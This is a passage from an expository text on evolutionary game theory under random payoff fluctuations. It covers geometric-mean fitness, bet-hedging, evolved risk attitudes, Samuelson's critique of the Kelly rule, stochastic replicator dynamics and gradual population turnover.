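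This mistake gives wrong equilibria even when payoffs are constant. In the first Hawk-Dove matrix, a Hawk earns 2 and a Dove 1.5 against a Dove, while a Dove earns 1 and a Hawk 0.75 against a Hawk. Both ratios are 4/3, so the average logarithmic payoffs of Hawks and Doves are equal when half the population are Hawks. But Hawks in that population earn 1.375 on average and Doves 1.25, so Hawks keep spreading until they reach two thirds.

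Expected logarithmic utility cannot rank choices that all carry a risk of leaving no offspring, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, describes a model by Theodore Bergstrom in which squirrels gather nuts for a winter of unknown length. In Robson's version, a squirrel that gathers enough for a long winter survives the autumn with probability 1/2. One that gathers less survives the autumn with probability 3/4, but dies if the winter is long. A squirrel may die under either choice, so both have an expected logarithmic utility of minus infinity.

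A lineage consists of all the carriers of a strategy over the generations. If long winters have probability α, a lineage does best when each squirrel prepares for one with probability 3α, as long as 3α is at most 1. With one long winter in a hundred, about 3 per cent of squirrels should gather the larger store. The geometric mean of yearly survival is then 71 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if all squirrels prepare for a long winter and zero if none do, because the first long winter kills them all.

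### Why a lineage gains from randomising

An expected-utility maximiser never strictly gains by randomising, because expected utility, like expected payoff, is linear in the mixing probability. Taking logarithms of the payoffs changes the value of each pure strategy but preserves this linearity.

In the Stag Hunt with unreliable stags, logarithmic utility values pure stag hunting at 5.0 and pure hare hunting at 4.0 in a population that hunts only stag. It values hunting hare one time in six at 4.8, but the carriers of that mixture actually grow by a factor of about 6.95. The proposal also gets the equilibria wrong:

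| Measure of payoff | Equilibrium shares of hare hunting |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0, 0.56, 1 |
| Average logarithm of each individual's payoff | 0, 0.04, 1 |
| Geometric mean of the strategy's average payoff | 0.20, 0.50, 1 |

In 1982, William Cooper and Robert Kaplan analysed the advantage of randomising, which they called adaptive coin-flipping. *How Portfolio Theory Parallels Evolutionary Biology and Predicts Design by Coin-flipping* (Cooper, 2013) illustrates the advantage with rabbits whose winter coats are either white or dark. Half of all winters are snowy, and nothing in the autumn indicates which ones will be. White rabbits triple in number in snowy winters and dark rabbits triple in clear ones. Otherwise their numbers stay the same.

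Over ten years with five winters of each kind, an all-white or all-dark population multiplies 243-fold. If each rabbit instead turns white with probability one half, the population doubles every year and multiplies 1,024-fold. Genes set only the probability of each colour, and chance during development determines which colour a particular rabbit gets. Every generation therefore starts the winter about half white, even if most dark rabbits left few offspring the year before.

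This breaks the independence axiom, a central assumption of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, someone who prefers *a* to *b* must also prefer a gamble that gives *a* with probability p and otherwise a third option *c* to a gamble that gives *b* with probability p and otherwise *c*. The usual form of the axiom also implies that a coin toss between two equally good options is just as good as either. White and dark coats are equally good, with a geometric mean of 1.73 each, but a coin toss between them has a geometric mean of 2.

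Robson showed in 1996 that selection can even favour a gamble that looks worse in every respect to the individual who takes it. In his example, which Okasha retells, the first gamble gives everybody in the population nine offspring or gives everybody one, with equal probability. In the second, each individual independently has an equal chance of 8.5 offspring or one. Anyone who considers only their own prospects should choose the first gamble, because it offers nine offspring instead of 8.5 at the same odds. But in the long run, the number of individuals taking the first gamble grows by a factor of 3 per generation, while the number taking the second grows by a factor of 4.75.

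The independence axiom fails here too. Nine offspring for certain are better than 8.5, so by the axiom, nine or one on a coin toss should be better than 8.5 or one. This need not hold, because selection depends on whether others get the same outcome at the same time, as well as on an individual's possible outcomes and their probabilities. No utility function defined on an individual's own offspring can take others' outcomes into account.

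### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson disputed the advice that long-term investors should maximise the geometric mean of their returns, as Kelly's gambler does. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971, reprinted 2011), he accepted that someone who does so will almost certainly end up richer than someone who follows a different fixed plan, if there are enough rounds. But he argued that, however many rounds there are, this doesn't make it the right plan for everyone.

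Take the gambler whose tips are right 60 per cent of the time, and who by Kelly's rule stakes one fifth of the capital on each bet. Suppose that the gambler is more cautious than logarithmic utility implies and values a final fortune x at −1/x. This gambler wants the average of 1/x to be as small as possible. Under Kelly's rule, each bet multiplies that average by

0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1

so after ten bets or ten thousand, the gambler considers Kelly's plan no better than never betting. Staking about a tenth of the capital multiplies the average by 0.99 each time, which is the best this gambler can do. The preferred stake is the same for any number of rounds because the bets are independent, so the average of 1/x after many bets is a product of identical factors.

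*A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) defends Kelly's rule in practice but accepts Samuelson's points as theoretically correct. In 1,000 simulated runs of 700 favourable bets, Kelly's rule turned an initial 1,000 into more than 100,000 in 166 runs, but left only 18 in the worst run. With half the stakes, the worst result was 145 but only one run passed 100,000, so a reasonable person could prefer either plan.

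Samuelson's objection is about what people should want, so it does not affect the claim about which strategy takes over in evolution. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, Samuelson concedes that the person who maximises the average logarithm will, "with odds that go to one as N soars, beat me", where N is the number of plays. That is enough for the biological argument. If the two gamblers were lineages, the one that stakes a fifth would typically be about 150 times as large as the one that stakes a tenth after 1,000 generations, so the latter would become rare even if its members were content with the slower plan.

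But his warning about finite horizons does apply to evolution. The lineage that stakes a fifth has about a 30 per cent chance of being the smaller one after 100 generations, and about a 6 per cent chance after 1,000. Autzen and Okasha cite a similar example by the biologist Russell Lande, in which selection is weak and the type with the higher long-run growth rate may stay close to extinction for a long time.

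### Relative offspring numbers

Grafen proposed that individuals act as if they maximise expected relative fitness, which is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population's average in the same generation, then averaged arithmetically over environments. Philip Curry used this idea in 2001 to bring the choices that selection favours back within expected utility theory. Okasha explains that Curry and Robson do not contradict each other, because Robson defined an outcome as a number of offspring, while Curry defined it as a number relative to everyone else's, which already takes shared fluctuations into account.

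The Stag Hunt shows how this works. At the equilibrium where residents hunt hare 20 per cent of the time, and with the stag hunter's tiny payoff in bad generations set to zero, the residents average 7.2 in good generations and 0.8 in bad ones:

| | Good generation (probability 0.9) | Bad generation (probability 0.1) | Average relative payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hare hunter's payoff | 4 | 4 | |
| Relative to residents | 0.56 | 5 | 1 |
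| Stag hunter's payoff | 8 | 0 | |
| Relative to residents | 1.11 | 0 | 1 |

In these terms, the mixture and the equilibrium at 50 per cent are both ordinary Nash equilibria at which the two pure strategies tie. In general, a strategy is a stochastic Nash equilibrium exactly when it is a best reply to itself by arithmetic mean *relative* payoff. Two mixed equilibria are possible because payoffs are divided by the residents' average, which changes with the population.

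The same calculation answers Cooper's case for "coin-flipping altruism". He changes his rabbit example so that dark rabbits only double in clear winters. The best mixture is then 75 per cent white, although a dark rabbit averages 1.5 offspring and a white one 2. Cooper concludes that the dark rabbits sacrifice their own prospects for the good of the population. But the population grows by a factor of 2.5 in snowy winters and 1.25 in clear ones, when dark rabbits do well. Relative to the population, white rabbits earn 1.2 or 0.8 and dark ones 0.4 or 1.6, so both average 1.

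Grafen's account lets us find an equilibrium using arithmetic means, but we still need the logarithm to tell whether it is strong, because a strategy that ties on average relative payoff can still become rarer.

The account also depends on the assumption that every mixture can arise by mutation, which Grafen considers untrue but often reasonable. Robson's two gambles show what happens without it. In a population where everyone separately takes the chance of 8.5 or one, the average payoff is 4.75. Mutants that always take the shared gamble of nine or one have an average relative payoff of 5/4.75 ≈ 1.05, yet their numbers relative to the residents fall by about 37 per cent per generation in the long run. Because the average is above 1, some mixture of the two gambles can invade, and the best one takes the shared gamble about 7 per cent of the time, but the residents are safe if such mixtures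 cannot arise.

### Which attitudes to risk should evolve?

Individuals could also reach the favoured choices by misjudging probabilities. Okasha describes a result by McNamara in which individuals maximise their average number of offspring, but give extra weight to environments where the population does badly. Each environment's weight is its probability divided by the population's average payoff there, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. At the Stag Hunt's 20 per cent equilibrium, bad generations have a true probability of 0.1 but a weight of 0.5. With that weight, stag and hare hunting both average 4. Price and Jones, in *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk*, also link evolutionary success to pessimism of this kind.

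Okasha doubts that animals could keep track of how many offspring everyone else has. Evolution may instead have produced individuals that care about their own offspring, or about food and sex. Such individuals would violate expected utility theory when they made the choices that selection favours.

Economists have also asked whether shared risk is always worse than individual risk. Robatto and Szentes (2017), in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, modelled populations in continuous time. They found that individuals should treat the two alike when the shared risk comes from changing birth and death rates, but not when it comes from disasters that kill part of the population at once. Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved attitudes to idiosyncratic and aggregate risk in age-structured populations*, added age to such models. They found that the two kinds of risk then differ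 again in their effects, and that shared risk in the fertility of the young can even speed up population growth.

Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, report 2024 experiments by Ryan Oprea and Robalino in which people treated the two kinds of risk differently, even though only the participants in the room shared the outcome. This fits an evolved dislike of shared risk, but the participants could have other reasons to care what happens to the rest of the group.

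In other work, the population that grows fastest in the long run contains people with different attitudes to risk. Heller and Nehama (2021), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, consider individuals who must choose either a sure payoff of 1 or a shared gamble, which pays everyone who takes it the same amount, 4 or 0.25 with equal probability. The long-run growth factor is 1 if everyone makes the same choice, whichever it is, but 1.25 if half take the gamble. Varied risk preferences can produce this split when individuals can neither divide their own choice between the two options nor observe what others do.

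In the best population, the boldest individuals value a gamble at its arithmetic mean (here 2.125) and the most cautious at its harmonic mean (here 0.47). Heller and Nehama simulated 10.7 million choices between random gambles and sure payoffs. A population in which everyone had logarithmic utility fell 2.1 per cent short of the highest possible growth factor. A population whose risk aversion was spread evenly, on a standard scale, between the levels that give the arithmetic and harmonic means fell only 0.14 per cent short. In life-insurance data that Heller and Nehama cite, about 80 per cent of people fall within that range, but those data concern money, not numbers of offspring.

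## What happens when each individual plays a single pure strategy?

When payoffs are constant, it makes no difference whether every animal plays Hawk two thirds of the time or two thirds of the animals always play Hawk. It does matter when payoffs fluctuate for all animals together. In a polymorphic population, where each animal always plays the same move, the random payoffs in one generation change the mix of types in the next. Animals that each play a mixed strategy choose their moves afresh every generation, so their mix stays the same.

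In Cooper's rabbit example, white rabbits triple in number in snowy winters and dark rabbits triple in clear ones. Otherwise their numbers stay the same. Suppose that rabbits inherit their colour and that half of them are white. In a snowy winter the population doubles, and three quarters of it is then white. If the next winter is clear, only the dark quarter triples, so the population grows by 50 per cent. It has tripled over the two winters, while a population whose colours are random every year has quadrupled.

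White and dark rabbits have the same geometric mean payoff, so if the winters came at random, nearly all the rabbits would be one colour after a long time, as in Gillespie's model. Two pure types can persist together only if each tends to increase when it becomes rare. This can happen in a game because payoffs depend on how common each type is.

### When can two pure types coexist?

Let P₁ and P₂ be the average payoffs of two pure types in a given generation. They depend on that generation's environment and on its mix of types. The replicator rule multiplies the ratio of the two types' numbers by P₁/P₂. If both types persist, the logarithm of this ratio can't keep rising or falling, so its average change is zero. This gives the condition that Stollmeier and Nagler derive for coexistence:

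geometric mean of P₁ = geometric mean of P₂

The averages run over payoffs and population composition together, because the mix moves with the environment.

An easier test is mutual invasion, in which each type can increase when rare. Let aᵢⱼ again be what pure strategy i earns against pure strategy j. Type 2 can invade type 1 if a₂₁ has a higher geometric mean than a₁₁, and type 1 can invade type 2 if a₁₂ has a higher geometric mean than a₂₂. Norman's two versions of a gene persisted for this reason. *Protected polymorphisms and evolutionary stability of patch-selection strategies in stochastic environments* proves a similar result for two types that differ only in how they divide themselves among habitat patches. If both have positive growth rates when rare, they coexist, and their numbers settle into a lasting probability distribution. If one has a negative growth rate when rare, the other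 displaces it from any starting point.

In a game, each type may instead keep the other out. In the Stag Hunt with unreliable stags, pure stag hunters and pure hare hunters each decline when rare. The population therefore ends up with only one type, even though mixers have two strong mixed equilibria.

The stag hunters' resistance is also fragile. A single bad generation raises the hare hunters' share of the population from 1 per cent to 80 per cent.

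### Unequal average payoffs

Equal geometric means usually require unequal arithmetic means. Stollmeier and Nagler call such coexistence "unfair", because one type persistently earns more on average but never takes over. For small fluctuations, the condition is approximately

μ₁ − σ₁²/(2μ₁) = μ₂ − σ₂²/(2μ₂)

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of each type's payoff. The type with the more variable payoff must have the higher average.

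One example is the Hawk-Dove game with an average resource value V of 1 and an average injury cost C of 1.5. Hawks are the majority when payoffs are constant. Doves become the majority when V or C fluctuates enough around the same average, whether periodically or at random. Fluctuations in either hurt Hawks more than Doves, because a Hawk that meets a Dove gains or loses the whole change in V, while two Doves share it, and only Hawks risk the injury cost C.

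The reversal can be calculated for the Hawk-Dove matrix with a background payoff of 1. Let C stay at 1.5 and let V alternate between a low and a high value:

| Value of the resource | Share of Hawks before low and high generations | Hawks' arithmetic mean | Doves' arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 67% | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 62% and 57% | 1.26 | 1.21 | 1.20 |
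| 0 and 2 | 41% and 33% | 1.56 | 1.34 | 1.29 |

In the second row, variance lowers the geometric mean payoff by about 0.058 offspring per generation for Hawks and about 0.005 for Doves. This difference accounts for nearly all of the gap between their arithmetic means. "Unfair" is misleading if reproductive success is what counts, since neither type gains on the other in the long run.

Stollmeier and Nagler show that fluctuations do not shift the mix at which the types coexist if both strategies' payoffs against a given opponent rise and fall by the same amount. They also found that the form of the noise matters little. In one game, uniform, normal, two-valued and alternating noise of the same strength led to similar long-run distributions.

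### How noise turns one game into another

Larger fluctuations can change which states are stable. In an example of Stollmeier and Nagler's, the payoffs alternate between the upper and lower signs in this matrix, which includes a background payoff of 10:

| | against type 1 | against type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Type 1** | 11.1 ∓ 0.33σ | 10.8 ± σ |
| **Type 2** | 12 | 10 |

Without noise this is a Hawk-Dove game, and type 1 makes up 47 per cent of the population. The average payoffs are the same for every σ, but the stable states are not:

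| Size of the swing, σ | Stable states |
|---|---|
| Below about 4.07 | Coexistence |
| About 4.07 to 6.4 | Coexistence, or type 2 alone |
| Above about 6.4 | Type 2 alone |

The invasion test gives the first threshold. A rare type 1 individual among type 2 individuals alternately earns 10.8 + σ and 10.8 − σ, so its geometric mean payoff is √(116.64 − σ²). This falls below type 2's steady payoff of 10 when σ exceeds about 4.08.

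Coexistence survives beyond that point because type 1's payoff varies less when it is common. Its payoff against its own type swings the opposite way from its payoff against type 2, so the swings partly cancel. Type 1 can therefore persist at a high share but can't recover from a low one. If σ rises past 6.4 and type 1 dies out, lowering σ to 5 will not bring it back, even if a few type 1 individuals appear. This coexistence depends on regular alternation. If the signs came at random, a long enough run of bad generations would eventually push type 1 below the share from which it can recover.

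Stollmeier and Nagler classify the game above 6.4 as a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the usual version of that game, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but two defectors earn less than two cooperators. Here type 2 takes over, as defectors would, although everyone would earn more on average if the whole population were type 1.

Noise can also help cooperators. In another example, cooperators earn 13 against each other and 11 against defectors, while defectors earn 14 against cooperators and alternately 12 + σ and 12 − σ against each other. Defectors can always invade, because 14 is more than 13. Cooperators can invade when the geometric mean of the defectors' payoffs against each other, √(144 − σ²), is below 11, which happens when σ exceeds about 4.8. The two types then coexist, although defecting has the higher average payoff against either type.

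With σ at 6, the cooperators' share alternates between 33 and 26 per cent. Defectors average 12.4 offspring and cooperators 11.6, and both have a geometric mean of 11.6. Ignoring this alternation and solving for a fixed share that equalises the geometric means would give 19 per cent. The true share is higher because the alternation hurts defectors. Their good generations start with more cooperators, so fewer defectors meet each other and get the high payoff. Their bad generations start with fewer cooperators, so more defectors meet each other and get the low payoff.

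Cooperators survive here only because defectors' payoffs are volatile, and cooperation itself earns no extra reward. *Environmental stochastic fluctuations lead to different evolutionary directions of strategies* (2025) reports a related effect in finite populations under weak selection. Average payoffs alone determined the direction of evolution when payoff noise was weak, but under strong noise the variances also mattered, and more variable payoffs for defectors favoured cooperation.

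### Mixers can invade

Stollmeier and Nagler warn that unfair states are not stable against new mutations. They expect new strategies to exploit or escape the inequality, for example by changing how fast they reproduce in different environments. They also mention bet-hedging as a possibility.

A mutant's long-run growth rate is a concave function of how often it plays each strategy. When the two pure types coexist, their geometric mean payoffs are equal, so the curve has the same height at both ends and is higher everywhere in between. Any mixture of the two strategies can therefore invade, unless the pure types earn the same payoff in every generation.

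In the Hawk-Dove game where V alternates between 0 and 2, a mutant that plays Hawk half the time earns 0.84 when V is 0 and 2.05 when V is 2. Its geometric mean is 1.32, compared with 1.29 for pure Hawks and Doves, so while it is rare its share of the population grows by about 1.7 per cent per generation on average. Pure types are therefore likely to keep coexisting under shared fluctuations only where individuals cannot randomise, for instance because a single gene fixes each animal's behaviour.

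### When the mix stays constant

The mix of types stays constant only if both types earn the same payoff in every environment. All strategies then do equally well, so the corresponding mixed strategy is only a weak equilibrium. Li and colleagues point out that a strong mixed equilibrium therefore never corresponds to a constant mix of pure types. In classical games, a mixed Nash equilibrium always does.

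Even where a constant mix of pure types exists, its stability can differ from that of the mixed strategy. In the earlier matching game, two players earn 2 + η if their actions match and 2 if they differ, where η is 1 with probability p and −1 otherwise. If one pure type makes up slightly more than half the population, a generation with η = 1 multiplies the excess over half by 1.2, and one with η = −1 multiplies it by 2/3. These changes compound, so the excess dies out if the geometric mean of the multipliers is below 1, which requires p below about 0.69.

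For half-and-half mixers, the arithmetic mean of the same multipliers decides, which gives the earlier threshold of 0.625.

| Probability that η = 1 | Equal mix of pure types | Half-and-half mixed strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.625 | Stable | SES |
| 0.625 to 0.69 | Stable | Not SES |
| Above 0.69 | Unstable | Not SES |

If payoffs were constant at their means, both would lose their stability at p = 0.5. Here the payoff fluctuations stabilise coexistence, because matching gives a high payoff in rich generations and a low one in lean generations.

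Reversing that link destabilises coexistence. Suppose matching players always earn 2, while players who differ earn 1 with probability p and 3 otherwise. Matching then pays more than differing only in lean generations. A small deviation from the equal mix is multiplied by 4/3 in those generations and by 0.8 in the others, so the equal mix is unstable once p exceeds about 0.44. When p is between about 0.44 and 0.5, the equal mix is unstable even though differing pays more on average.

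*Stochastic replicator dynamics and evolutionary stability* (2022) found that in continuous time, too, the mixed strategy corresponding to a stable constant mix of types need not be SES. In the same model, a pure strategy was SES against mixtures whenever a population using only that strategy was stable against the other pure type. This doesn't hold with separate generations, where mutants that hunt hare only occasionally can invade a population of pure stag hunters even though pure hare hunters can't.

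### Shared shocks in continuous time

Economists and mathematicians have mostly studied polymorphic populations under noise in continuous time. Their standard model comes from Fudenberg and Harris (1992), in *Evolutionary dynamics with aggregate shocks*. Payoffs in this model are growth rates per unit of time, so they can be negative, and the background payoff no longer matters. If Zᵢ is the number of individuals that play strategy i, then

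dZᵢ = Zᵢ (πᵢ dt + σᵢ dWᵢ)

Here πᵢ is the expected growth rate of strategy i against the current mix of opponents. The term dWᵢ is a random shock with mean zero and variance dt, independent of earlier shocks and of the shocks to other strategies. The shock affects all players of strategy i equally, and σᵢ sets its strength.

Over a short interval, the population is multiplied by 1 + πᵢ dt + σᵢ dWᵢ. To find long-run growth, take the logarithm, using ln(1 + y) ≈ y − y²/2:

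d ln Zᵢ ≈ πᵢ dt + σᵢ dWᵢ − ½σᵢ² (dWᵢ)²

The other squared terms vanish as the interval shrinks, but this one remains. The square of each shock averages dt, and over many short intervals the sum of the squares settles at the elapsed time. Replacing (dWᵢ)² with dt gives

d ln Zᵢ = (πᵢ − ½σᵢ²) dt + σᵢ dWᵢ

This step applies Itô's formula, the chain rule for random processes of this kind. It gives the same correction as the earlier approximation, half the variance divided by the mean, because the mean growth factor over a short interval is close to 1.

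The total population cancels when one type's share is divided by another's. Hofbauer and Imhof (2009), in *Time Averages, Recurrence and Transience in the Stochastic Replicator Dynamics*, therefore analyse a corrected game with payoffs

ãᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ − ½σᵢ²

Each strategy's effective payoff against every opponent is reduced by half the variance of that strategy's own noise. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2014), in *Imitation Dynamics with Payoff Shocks*, attribute this correction to noise that acts first on population sizes and then on shares. The correction does not appear in their own model, in which individuals imitate successful strategies.

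### What the corrected game predicts

With two strategies, a population can converge to a single pure type only if that type is a strict Nash equilibrium of the corrected game. If it is, a population that starts close enough to it converges with probability close to one. In *The Long-Run Behavior of the Stochastic Replicator Dynamics*, Imhof (2005) had proved stability under a more demanding condition, that a strategy's payoff exceed every alternative's by at least the strategy's full noise variance. Hofbauer and Imhof showed that its payoff need only be higher after half of each strategy's own noise variance is subtracted from that strategy's payoff.

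The population never settles at a constant mix, but its average mix over time can equal the mixed Nash equilibrium of the corrected game. Suppose two types persist together. Over a long period, the average change in the logarithm of their ratio is zero and the shocks average out, so their corrected payoffs must be equal on average. Because payoffs are linear in the population's shares, the corrected payoffs are also equal at the average mix, which is therefore the equilibrium.

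For the Hawk-Dove game with V = 1 and C = 1.5, this gives

average share of Hawks = 2/3 − 2/3 × (σ²_Hawk − σ²_Dove)

If the Hawks' noise variance exceeds the Doves' by 0.25, Hawks make up half the population on average. Their mean growth rate is then 0.125 higher than the Doves', so this coexistence is also unfair in Stollmeier and Nagler's sense. Hawks die out if the difference in variance reaches 1.

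When both types are equally noisy, the average share stays at two thirds however strong the noise is. But the average can describe the population poorly. Hofbauer and Imhof consider a game in which two players each gain 1 if they choose different actions and nothing otherwise. With equal noise variances σ², each type averages half the population, and the proportion of encounters between different types is 1/(2 + σ²), which falls from one half without noise to one quarter when σ² is 2. Under very strong noise, the population spends nearly all its time close to one pure type or the other.

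Weak noise has much milder effects. *Robust Permanence and Impermanence for the Stochastic Replicator Dynamic* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2007) describes Fudenberg and Harris's finding that a Hawk-Dove population under weak noise spends nearly all its time near the ESS. Imhof extended this result to any number of strategies, provided the ESS uses all of them.

A strategy dies out if some alternative does better against every opponent in the corrected game. Imhof applied a result of this kind to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defectors die out if their noise variance exceeds the cooperators' by more than twice the largest advantage of defecting. If the average payoffs in Stollmeier and Nagler's Prisoner's Dilemma are treated as growth rates, that advantage is 1 against both cooperators and defectors, so the defectors' variance must exceed the cooperators' by more than 2.

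Defectors disappear in Imhof's model but persist in Stollmeier and Nagler's because the noise has a different source. In Imhof's model, a defector's payoff fluctuates whoever the opponent is. In Stollmeier and Nagler's, only payoffs from encounters between defectors fluctuate, so defectors face less noise as they become rare. Imhof calls the spread of cooperation reasonable because everyone earns more when all cooperate than when all defect. But the condition does not include that comparison, and any strategy with sufficiently steady payoffs would benefit in the same way.

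A Stag Hunt has two strict equilibria, and the population converges to one of them if the noise is weak enough for both to remain strict after the correction. Fudenberg and Harris also allowed for mutation, which lets a population leave an equilibrium. According to a review of *Evolutionary dynamics with aggregate shocks*, they identified a class of games in which the long-run distribution concentrates on the risk-dominant equilibrium, where everyone plays the strategy that does better against an evenly split population. In the first Stag Hunt, where hare always yields 2 and stag yields 4 or 1, that strategy is stag, because it averages 2.5 against such a population.

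### Itô and Stratonovich noise

The half-variance correction depends on what the growth rate πᵢ means. The equation above uses Kiyosi Itô's interpretation, in which πᵢ is the growth rate of the *expected* population. Ruslan Stratonovich's interpretation treats the shocks as an idealised form of rapid but smooth fluctuations in the growth rate. The ordinary rules of calculus then apply, so the logarithm of the population grows at an average rate of πᵢ, without a correction.

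Suppose the growth *factor* over a short period is 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. Its arithmetic mean is 1, but one period of each multiplies the population by 0.99, so random changes in the factor reduce typical growth without changing the expected factor. If instead the growth *rate* is +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, the factors are e^0.1 ≈ 1.105 and e^−0.1 ≈ 0.905. Their product is exactly 1 and their arithmetic mean is about 1.005, so random changes in the rate raise the expected factor but leave typical growth unchanged.

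Hofbauer and Imhof show that the Stratonovich equation is equivalent to an Itô equation in which each strategy's payoffs are higher by ½σᵢ². Subtracting the correction of ½σᵢ² restores the original payoffs, so every strict Nash equilibrium of the original game is stable under the Stratonovich interpretation, however strong the noise.

This is consistent with the geometric mean rule, because the Itô and Stratonovich readings use the same symbol for different averages. An Itô payoff corresponds to the logarithm of the expected growth factor and needs a correction for variance, whereas a Stratonovich payoff corresponds to the average logarithm of the growth factor, which already includes that correction. A biologist therefore needs to apply the correction when estimating payoffs from offspring numbers averaged across years, but not when averaging yearly log growth.

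## Does the rule hold when strategies spread by imitation or gradual turnover?

When generations are separate, the geometric mean decides best replies because every member of a population is replaced under the same conditions. Many populations turn over more gradually. Trees in a forest die at different times, and people who copy one another's behaviour rarely all switch on the same day.

### Replacing a fraction at a time

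Suppose that in each period a fraction τ of the population dies at random, and newcomers fill the vacant places in proportion to payoff. The survivors keep their places whatever the conditions. If r is a rare mutant's payoff divided by the residents', each period multiplies the mutants' share by

1 + τ(r − 1)

With complete turnover (τ = 1), this factor is r, so the geometric mean of r decides the best reply. When τ is small, the logarithm of the factor is close to τ(r − 1), so the arithmetic mean of r decides it instead.

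Consider again the mutant that earns 5 or 0.5, with equal probability, against residents that always earn 2:

| Fraction replaced per period | Factor in a good period | Factor in a bad period | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.06 |
| 0.01 | 1.015 | 0.9925 | 1.004 |

The mutant dies out under complete turnover but invades if the fraction τ of the population replaced at a time is less than two thirds. Its growth factors are the same as those of a mutant that takes the risk with probability τ and otherwise plays safe. Under gradual turnover, the survivors buffer the mutant's numbers against bad payoffs, so a pure strategy gets the hedging benefit of a mixed one.

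However, the risky type doesn't take over. As it spreads, the population's average payoff rises in good periods and falls in bad ones, so the risky type earns high payoffs mainly when the average is also high. If turnover is slow, the population settles at one third risky and two thirds safe, where each type's payoff divided by the population's average payoff averages 1 over time.

Ecologists call a similar mechanism the storage effect. *Partial protection from fluctuating selection* describes models in which a refuge, such as a bank of dormant seeds, shields part of a population from fluctuating selection and so gives rare types an advantage.

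### One replacement per shock

Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) study the slowest possible turnover in *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments*. In their model, N individuals each play one of two strategies, cooperate or defect. At every step, a single random shock changes the payoffs of all encounters. One individual then becomes a parent, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen individual. The same step can describe social learning, with the parent as a role model and the replaced individual as a learner who copies it.

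Payoffs in this model can be negative. An individual with payoff Π has fitness exp(sΠ), where s is the strength of selection, so this model multiplies fitnesses, whereas the earlier models multiplied payoffs.

Let x be the cooperators' share, and let y = s(Π_C − Π_D) be the logarithm of a cooperator's fitness divided by a defector's. The parent is a cooperator with probability

p = xeʸ / (xeʸ + 1 − x)

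The replaced individual is a cooperator with probability x, so the number of cooperators changes by p − x on average. For small y,

p − x ≈ x(1 − x)[y + (1/2 − x)y²]

Now average over shocks. Write π_C and π_D for the mean payoffs, and σ_C and σ_D for the strategies' exposure to the shock, scaled so that a payoff's standard deviation is σ/√s. The mean of y is s(π_C − π_D), and the mean of y² is approximately s(σ_C − σ_D)². If one unit of time is N replacements, this gives

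dx/dt = s x(1 − x)[π_C − π_D + (1/2 − x)(σ_C − σ_D)²]

Without the last term, this is the classical replicator equation. That term is positive when cooperators are in the minority and negative when they are in the majority, so noise favours the rarer strategy. The term is zero if the shock affects both strategies equally.

For example, if cooperators are 10 per cent of the population and their fitness is equally likely to be twice or half the defectors', the parent is a cooperator with probability 18.2 per cent after a good shock and 5.3 per cent after a bad one. The average is 11.7 per cent, which is more than the cooperators' share, because a rare strategy has more room to gain than to lose.

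### Why complete turnover gives a different result

The same averages apply when the whole population is replaced at once. The cooperators' share goes from 10 per cent to either 18.2 or 5.3 per cent, so its expected value also rises to 11.7 per cent. *Strong amplification of quantitative genetic variation* derives this expected shift towards one half for two versions of a gene whose fitnesses fluctuate symmetrically from generation to generation.

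But with complete turnover the pull doesn't keep both types in the population. Because the two types have the same geometric mean fitness, the population eventually consists almost entirely of one or the other, as in Gillespie's model.

Gradual turnover changes the expected share by nearly the same amount as replacing everyone at once, but with much smaller random swings. In a population of 10,000, replacing everyone one at a time raises the cooperators' expected share by about 1.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of about 0.4. Replacing everyone at once raises it by 1.7 points, with a standard deviation of 6.5.

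The shock doesn't have to change at every replacement. Wang and colleagues also let each shock resemble the one before, and found qualitatively the same results as long as conditions change much faster than the population turns over. If conditions change much more slowly, the population has time to adapt to each state, and the equation no longer applies.

### Cooperation in a noisy Prisoner's Dilemma

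Wang and colleagues apply their equation to this game:

| | against cooperator | against defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | 1 | −1 |
| **Defector** | 8 | 0 |

Each payoff's exposure to noise is k times its mean. Defectors earn 1 + 6x more than cooperators on average, so the difference in exposure is k(1 + 6x). Cooperators increase when the noise term outweighs the defectors' advantage:

k²(1 + 6x)(1/2 − x) > 1

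The product (1 + 6x)(1/2 − x) is 1/2 when there are no cooperators and reaches its maximum of 2/3 when they are one sixth of the population. Noise can therefore sustain an existing group of cooperators before it lets rare ones invade:

| Noise level k | Stable outcomes | Cooperators' share in the mix |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.22 | Everyone defects | |
| 1.22 to 1.41 | Everyone defects, or a mix | 17% to 33% |
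| Above 1.41 | A mix | 33% to 50% |

If each generation replaced the whole population, noise would not help the cooperators. The logarithm of the ratio of cooperators to defectors would change by y per generation, and y averages −s(1 + 6x), so defectors would take over no matter how large k was.

The noise has to be very strong when selection is weak. With s = 0.1, the value in the published simulations, k = 1.22 means that each payoff's standard deviation is 3.9 times its mean, so the payoff of 8 has a standard deviation of about 31. Wang and colleagues report that the equation remains a good approximation under stronger selection, where fluctuations about as large as the payoffs are enough.

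Without noise, a game with two strategies has four possible patterns: the first strategy takes over, the second does, the two coexist, or whichever starts out common enough takes over. Noise adds three more. In two, the population ends up either with a mix or with one particular strategy alone. In the third, two mixes are stable. This holds however the payoffs are exposed to a single shared shock.

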